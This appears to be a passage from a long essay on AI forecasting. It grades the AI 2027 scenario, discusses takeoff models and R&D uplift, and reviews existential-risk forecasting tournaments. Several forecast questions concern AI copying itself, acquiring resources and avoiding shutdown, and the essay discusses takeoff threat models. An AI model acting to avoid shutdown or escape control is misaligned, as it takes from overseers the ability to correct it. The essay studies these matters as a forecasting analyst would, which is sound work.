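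| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| R&D uplift | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started |

On SWE-bench, AI made only about a fifth of the predicted improvement. The time-horizon result is harder to interpret because the graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error. Progress is at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the curve in that graph, but slightly ahead of a central curve from the April 2025 forecasting model. That model existed before the results, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the curve afterwards, so its success deserves less credit than a match with the published graph would.

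The revenue prediction was *AI 2027*'s most informative success, because many informed people got it wrong. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. But this success mainly supports the claim that AI products would sell well, since Christiano, who expects a smooth takeoff, also predicted fast-growing revenue.

Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations but often failed in practice, and specialised coding agents spread among programmers. But the race between the best American companies was closer than predicted, with at most two months between them instead of three to nine. Some of the scenario's successes are not evidence for its other predictions. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was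 already true when they published it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. SWE-bench had been one of the worst results, so removing it raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up.

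Kokotajlo and his colleagues also found a clearer miss in their August assessment. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. As far as they could tell, that hadn't happened.

### Stretching the rest of the story

Kokotajlo's rule for using these grades has four steps:

1. Write a detailed account of how you think the future will go.
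2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going in another direction. If they are on track, measure how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Make your forecast of the rest faster or slower to match.

The AI Futures Project counts from the scenario's start in April 2025, or 2025.25:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) / pace

If we place full coding automation at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, the rule gives these dates:

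| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 | 13 months |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 | 16 months |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | 18 months |
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | 20 months |

In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff at 65% to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The rule has had little effect on their own forecasts. When Kokotajlo used it in August, it moved his date for coding automation only one month earlier, because his other methods already gave similar dates.

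A serious weakness of the rule is that it assumes takeoff will come and estimates only when. If progress had run at 30% of the scenario's pace, the formula would have put superintelligence in 2034. Step 3 allows for events to go in another direction, but it gives no threshold for deciding that they have, so slow progress pushes back the predicted date without making takeoff any less likely.

Applying the same rule to the doomsday equation shows the danger. World population reached 4.1 billion in 1975, which the equation predicted for 1981. In the fifteen years since 1960, population had therefore gone through more than twenty-one years of predicted growth, about 1.4 times the predicted pace. The rule would have moved doomsday from 2026 to about 2007, even though the growth rate had already begun to fall.

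The rule also applies the same pace to every step. At 65% of the predicted pace, a twelve-month takeoff would take about eighteen months. Whether this is reasonable depends on why progress was slow. If chips or electricity ran short, a takeoff that relied on better software could still be fast. If each software improvement needed more research than expected, the takeoff would also slow down, possibly by much more than a third, because a small change in the strength of a feedback loop compounds.

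### Are faster timelines evidence of a faster takeoff?

Lifland argues that the early and late steps are linked. Much of his uncertainty is about how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research. If they automate coding within a year, it took less of both than he thought it might, so getting from there to superintelligence will probably take less too. The same unknown quantity affects both predictions, and a link of this kind let the geologist infer past climates from magnetism.

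The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this reasoning into a simulation. It divides AI research into coding and *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding alone can't sustain a takeoff, because researchers with unlimited programming help would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Better taste lets them learn more from each experiment, so the fastest takeoffs in the model come mainly from taste.

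Two quantities determine whether that feedback speeds up. For every tenfold gain in software efficiency, research effort increases by a factor of 10^M, because the AI has better taste. To produce that gain, the total research done so far must increase by a factor of 10^β. If M is greater than β, each gain in efficiency brings more extra research than the next gain requires. In this simplified version, each doubling of uplift takes

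b = 2^(β/M − 1)

times as long as the one before. The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7, which requires M to be about twice β. The newer model's median is 1.2, with M at about four fifths of β.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and nothing except research taste improves. Ten doublings then take 13 months if b is 0.7 and almost nine years if b is 1.2. Since the first doubling takes four months in both cases, we could learn nothing about b from observing it. The second doubling takes 2.8 months if b is 0.7 and 4.8 months if b is 1.2. The divergence point on this question therefore comes only after AI has taken over AI research.

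With Lifland's parameters, b is 0.7 or less in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those in which AI becomes superhuman at coding in 2027. Superhuman coding in 2027 is therefore about 2.6 times as likely in simulations with a takeoff that aggressive as in the others.

That would be useful evidence, but it concerns a date that nobody knows yet. The graded predictions affect it only by making superhuman coding in 2027 more or less likely. Suppose that a tenth of the simulations reach it in that year. The share with an aggressive takeoff is then 35% among those and 15% among the others. If good early results double the probability of superhuman coding in 2027 from 10% to 20%, and tell us nothing else about takeoff, the probability of an aggressive takeoff rises from 17% to

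0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 19%

Even this small increase depends on choices by the modellers. Part of the correlation comes from the model's structure, because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after superhuman coding. The modellers also specified that AI systems that improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at research taste. In climate science, researchers can compare models from separate groups and test a link on the next generation of models. These simulations all come from one model, and there is no past takeoff to compare them with.

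Kokotajlo himself doubts that slow early progress implies a slower takeoff. If automated coding arrives late, companies will have built far more data centres by then, and the first methods that work may waste most of that computing power. Improving those methods could then make takeoff extremely fast. In that case slow early progress would be evidence of a faster takeoff, and the stretching rule would lengthen the predicted takeoff when it should shorten it.

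So far, the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more because of its own modelling than because of events. The new model's median date for superhuman coding was five years later than the old one's. About 0.6 years of that difference came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from decisions about how to model research, such as accounting for software improvements getting harder to find, which the old model had left out by mistake. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence on takeoff speed in 2026 and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

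### Ordinary progress, then a break

A reader of Second Thoughts, a blog by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories. Things go on more or less normally until early 2027, and then AI leaps from good benchmark results to doing most office work. The reader argued that the normal part doesn't imply the leap, because jobs contain a lot of awkward work that AI shows no sign of learning to handle.

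In other words, *AI 2027* is a bundled theory. That label fairly describes what its grades can support, but it leaves out how the scenario links its two stories. In the scenario, automated coding speeds up research, and faster research produces AI that can do the remaining work. Someone who finds that mechanism plausible can connect the stories, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the first story's success.

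METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its author regards it as a model of timelines and not of takeoff, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. The forecast could be right whether takeoff then lasts months or decades.

Newman also contrasts an "explosive" view of AI with an "it's complicated" view, and writes that the two don't diverge much before strong AI arrives. He links to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written jointly by the teams behind the two works. *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, is an essay published the same month as the scenario. Its authors, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

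Newman first wrote that the views "do not diverge" before strong AI. Lifland replied that this would mean there is no evidence until then, although Newman's own post tried to judge which view the evidence favored. Newman agreed he had overstated the point and added the word "much". Lifland expects a lot of evidence before strong AI, but thinks researchers will have to look for it, run informative experiments and interpret the results carefully. He worries that people won't change their minds if no single result is decisive.

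Lifland is right that the likelihood ratios needn't all be 1. If businesses adopt AI slowly because it fails at practical work, as some sceptics expect, revenue should grow more slowly than the scenario predicted. But the revenue figures are hard to interpret. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a very steep rise, which suggests that many businesses are already finding uses for AI. Newman agrees that the figures are extraordinary for such a young technology, but thinks they are low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores imply. This suggests that the scores overstate AI's practical abilities or that businesses find it hard to use. Both accounts fit the same figures, so the figures do little to distinguish between them.

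Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability. Readers of the AI Futures Project's August update mentioned pilot projects at large companies and deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Conversely, competition can hold revenue down by lowering prices, even as AI gets better.

### The dispute over a score of 17%

R&D uplift should be the most informative of the early measures, because the scenario's takeoff is a self-reinforcing rise in uplift. Its pace score was only 17%, one of the lowest. Newman argued that this mattered more than the 65% average, which he thought mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

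Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was misleading. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They have since lowered that starting figure, so their estimate for the end of 2025 is now close to their original estimate for early 2025. Kokotajlo said that the speedup had been rising about as steeply as he expected, but from a lower level.

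An invented example shows how this produces a low score. Suppose they thought in April 2025 that uplift was 1.30 and would reach 1.60 by early 2026, but now think that it was 1.10 and has reached 1.35. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from the original starting figure, which is 17% of the predicted pace, since the predicted rise was 0.30. It has risen by 0.25 from the corrected starting figure, which is 83% of that pace.

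(The two men worded the score differently. Kokotajlo denied that progress was only 17% as fast as expected, while Lifland wrote that it was "17% slower", which would be a pace of 83%. But Lifland also said that they had used the original starting figure, and that fits a pace of 17% better.)

The difference matters a great deal for the stretching rule, under which a pace of 17% would make every remaining stage take six times as long. But if uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, the example's uplift of 1.35 will reach 1.60 in about four months. The scenario would then be four months late and needn't fall any further behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that measuring a pace is less natural for uplift than for the other quantities.

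Kokotajlo and Lifland's explanation is a good reason not to read 17% as the speed of progress, but the prediction still failed. They misjudged how much AI was helping researchers at the time, even though they could ask those researchers. Their takeoff forecast depends on estimating the same thing for AI systems that don't exist yet, so those estimates deserve less confidence than before.

### Measuring uplift directly

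Better measurements of uplift would help, but the existing ones differ widely. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

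Surveys of staff at Anthropic give much higher figures. The AI Futures Project reports that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over the roughly seven months to April 2026. But the 1.25 figure came from thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. Kokotajlo settled on a current coding uplift of 2, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months.

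He expects AI to be able to replace all of a company's programmers when coding uplift reaches about 20. Counting from August 2026, that gives very different dates depending on today's figure:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Date when uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

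A reader of the August update questioned this extrapolation, since AI could make programmers twenty times as fast while every project still needed one. One reply was that AI is already doing more and more of the work, so uplift indicates how close AI is to doing all of it. That seems plausible for routine programming, but if one part of the job proves much harder than the rest, uplift could be high for years before companies can do without programmers.

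Coding uplift also produces a smaller R&D uplift. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that doubling coding speed accelerates AI research as a whole by much less than a factor of two. Lifland recalls that in their model even unlimited coding help makes research only about fifteen times as fast. Rapid growth in coding uplift is therefore good evidence that coding automation is coming, but weaker evidence about what will follow it.

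Measuring is getting harder, too. METR has found that many programmers no longer want to work without AI, and a trial needs programmers who are willing to. Time horizons are also becoming less useful as a measure, because METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models.

The three methods of forecasting when coding will be automated, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, now give similar dates. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without calculating the results and became somewhat more confident when the results agreed. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the same few people chose the parameters with the same general expectations about AI. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple uplift model before he set his own figures for it. All three methods forecast the date of coding automation, so their agreement isn't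 evidence about whether the takeoff that follows will be fast.

The forecast also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. A reader replying to titotal, a blogger who had criticised the original forecast, removed this assumption from the December 2025 version of the model. The model then forecast that AI would not automate coding until 2042. Kokotajlo made a similar change with his own parameters and got 2034.

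Measuring AI's research taste is the closest thing to a direct test of the last step. Lifland told AXRP that his estimate of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI improves at research taste, and that almost nobody had studied it publicly. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 on the forecasting model's scale. A few such results should be better evidence about takeoff than another year of revenue figures, although the most important research decisions may not have answers that anyone can check quickly.

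### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Many people took *AI 2027* seriously because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the future of AI year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't check the date could have taken the 2021 forecast for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. It wasn't right about everything. For instance, Kokotajlo later acknowledged that AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared.

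This success is evidence that Kokotajlo has unusually good judgement about AI. Suppose that someone with such judgement has a 50% chance of writing a scenario that holds up this well, and an ordinary forecaster has a 5% chance. The success then favours good judgement by ten to one. The ratio would be much lower if many people had written such scenarios and everyone remembered only the best. With twenty ordinary forecasters, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did this well. But detailed scenarios were rare, so this kind of selection probably doesn't explain much of his success.

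If we trust Kokotajlo's judgement, his current views are more likely to be right, but they don't always match *AI 2027*. Early in 2026 he moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The success of his 2021 scenario was equally good evidence for both dates.

Kokotajlo's record is also little evidence for the particular theory of takeoff in *AI 2027*. He says his 2021 scenario came almost entirely from intuition, not from a model of AI systems speeding up AI research. The scenario stopped in 2026 because he left the following years for a sequel, which became *AI 2027*. His record so far therefore shows skill at predicting the years before takeoff.

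## Forecasting tournaments: does short-run accuracy carry over to long-run forecasts?

As Kokotajlo's record illustrates, a forecaster's early success can support their long-run predictions because it is evidence of skill, even if no theory connects the predictions. For example, someone who correctly forecast the price of hydrogen might deserve more trust when they make forecasts about AI.

Even a good record may provide only weak evidence of good long-range judgement by this route. Suppose the record raises the probability that a forecaster has good short-range judgement from 0.50 to 0.75. Suppose also that the probability of good long-range judgement is 0.6 for forecasters with good short-range judgement and 0.4 for those without it. The record then raises the probability of good long-range judgement by only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

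Nobody has measured how well skill at short-run forecasting carries over to forecasts many decades ahead. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that most research on forecasting covers political questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others on 25-year forecasts. Experts still did better than simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than on two-year forecasts.

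### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's record is too little data to test this route. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

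The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely changed either figure.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

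But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A takeoff would break the trend, so these questions are a poor test of anyone's ability to foresee one. A forecaster who always expects trends to continue would have scored well up to 2025 but would miss a takeoff.

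The two groups' forecasts of AI progress differed more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened, and the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
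| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four measure progress in language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one test, with a ratio of about 3.

Suppose someone began by trusting the two groups equally, and so put the risk of extinction from AI at 1.7%, the average of their figures. If whichever group is right about benchmarks is also right about extinction, a ratio of 3 raises this to 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to 3.0%. If the same group is right about both only 60% of the time, the estimate rises to between 1.8% and 1.9%. As with the olympiad bet, the estimate depends more on how strongly the short-run and long-run questions are linked than on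 the size of the early success.

The climate questions are a reason to doubt that the link is strong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts on both AI and climate expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply expect a lot from technology in their own fields.

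### Accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The result shows that accurate forecasters don't favour either side. Suppose half the participants put some risk at 10% and half at practically zero, with the same mix among accurate and inaccurate forecasters. Giving the accurate ones ten times as much weight leaves the average at 5%. We can't conclude that short-run skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

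The result does suggest a limit on how far short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts. If the most accurate short-run forecasters disagree about 2100 as widely as everyone else, many of them must be badly wrong about it, so short-run accuracy can't be enough to ensure a good long-run forecast.

The tournament could have detected a strong link between skill and risk estimates but might have missed a moderate one. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.15 to pass the conventional test of significance. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, right around that threshold.

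The accuracy scores also seem to combine all the subjects. That makes sense for testing general skill, but it makes them a poor test of a particular theory of AI. Someone who expected rapid progress in both AI and climate technology would have gained points on one and lost them on the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who strongly believed in the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed. But we would also expect this pattern from people who sincerely hold a theory like Yudkowsky's, in which the world looks ordinary until shortly before the end. The participants who strongly believed in the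 danger also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This fits the psychological explanation better, because a theory of AI gives no reason to make that mistake.

### The value of a near-term question

The tournament's organisers had chosen its questions themselves. In April and May 2023 they tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. They recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The disputed prediction was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

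The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their median estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

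The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasts. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much someone can expect the answer to change their forecast.

In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe (B) at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 (A). If it does, she will raise her estimate of B to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, as they must for any consistent forecaster:

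0.35 × 8 − 0.65 × 4.3 = 0

The value of a question therefore has to measure the size of the change and ignore its direction.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure size with logarithms, because they think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the original probability of B and q the new one, the size of the change is

D(q) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

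and the value of the question is

P(A) × D(P(B|A)) + P(not-A) × D(P(B|not-A))

With base-10 logarithms, this gives their figure of 0.0045 for Alice. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question is about 2% as informative as that.

Alice's question would have ranked among the best for the concerned group. Their most valuable question resolving by 2030 was worth 2.4% of an oracle to the median participant, and the sceptics' was worth 1.2%. If each participant instead picks the question most valuable to them, the medians rise to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These higher figures are probably too high, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the forecasts, and choosing the highest of more than thirty rough estimates tends to select errors, as it did when climate scientists searched thousands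 of quantities for correlations.

Each group's most valuable question was about the risk estimates of people it trusted. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't change their own estimate if those researchers did. Participants may have expected that only important new evidence would change the minds of people they respect, but they were still relying on those people to interpret it.

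By contrast, learning whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year up to 2030 had no value for the median participant on either side.

### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

A question can be informative to one person without reducing a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also took all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and calculated how much closer the two could expect their views to be once they knew the answer.

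The best question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms) were the pair with the median result.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
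| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Only a negative finding would bring them closer. Combining their probabilities gives a 22.2% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is

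0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than before, or nearly 5% of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points and 5.35%, slightly more than these inputs give.)

Almost all of the reduction comes from Yael, and we can calculate it in another way:

(0.315 − 0.222) × (30.5 − 19.4) = 1.0 point

The first bracket is how far Yael's forecast of the finding is from the combined forecast, and the second is how much the finding would change her estimate of the risk. The product has the same structure as the transfer formula. If the two people agree about what will happen by 2030, or if the finding would not change their estimates of the risk, the expected gap stays the same.

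Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an almost perfect question, which is whether AI will cause explosive growth by 2030. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if the growth happened and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so they will nearly agree about the risk once they know whether it happened.

The real participants also disagreed about explosive growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But if it happened, their estimates of the risk would still be about 25 points apart, at 26% and 0.5%. One concerned participant would become less worried after a year of such growth if humanity survived it.

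The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

Several questions together might close more of the gap than any single question. If ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40%. But the answers are probably related. For example, AI is more likely to be able to avoid shutdown if it can also write and deploy new AI systems. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so we can't tell from their data how much a combination would help.

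### Same benchmark scores, different meanings

The survey by AI Digest, whose forecasters had expected only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, provides a larger sample over a shorter period. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

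| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but it wasn't more accurate. Its average accuracy score on these benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

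This sample is large enough to rule out a big difference in average accuracy between the two groups. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.09 in favour of the short-timeline group to 0.24 in favour of the others. By comparison, individual scores on the survey's leaderboard range from about −6 to 2.

However, the two groups' views were fairly close. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of those with "long" timelines still expected them within about fifteen years. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and most respondents were fairly new to AI work. The survey therefore can't show how these forecasters compare with people who expect AI to take many decades.

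People who expect human-level AI to take a long time may still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. An important part of their disagreement is how well benchmark scores measure progress towards such AI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of separate tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many pieces of work that run in parallel.

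In an invented example, two forecasters both give a high benchmark score (A) a probability of 0.80. The first gives automated AI research within ten years (B) a probability of 0.70 if A happens and 0.40 if it doesn't. The second gives B 0.12 if A happens and 0.07 if it doesn't. Their overall probabilities for B are therefore 0.64 and 0.11 before the result, and rise to 0.70 and 0.12 after the high score. The forecasters predicted A equally well and both became more confident in B, but they now disagree slightly more about B than before.

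### Why is the link so weak?

One explanation is that the differing long-run views don't imply different predictions for the next few years. The adversarial collaboration supports this. The median participant on each side gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, which could include extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Their main disagreements, few of which can be settled by 2030, were about later steps, such as how long AI takes to go far beyond human ability, what goals it develops and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

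The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. A successful forecast of benchmark scores doesn't show which approach works better for unprecedented events.

Poorly chosen questions are another possible explanation. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-term proxies for such long-run outcomes are hard to find. Poor questions explain the tournament's result fairly well, since many of its questions rewarded predicting no change. They explain the adversarial collaboration less well, because the participants spent weeks looking for questions that would change their minds. Better questions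 may still exist. The Forecasting Research Institute has invited readers to suggest some, but it also argues that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would settle their disagreement, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. That is plausible after long debate, though the two people in the almost perfect example show that it isn't logically necessary.

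Of the three explanations, small sample size accounts least well for the AI Digest result and best for details of the adversarial collaboration. The collaboration had eleven people on each side, so the ranking of most of its questions is uncertain. But the participants' forecasts imply that most of their disagreement will remain after 2030, and a larger sample of people who think the same way would give the same answer.

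More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99/0.91). The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to test directly whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 are still accurate over five to eight years.
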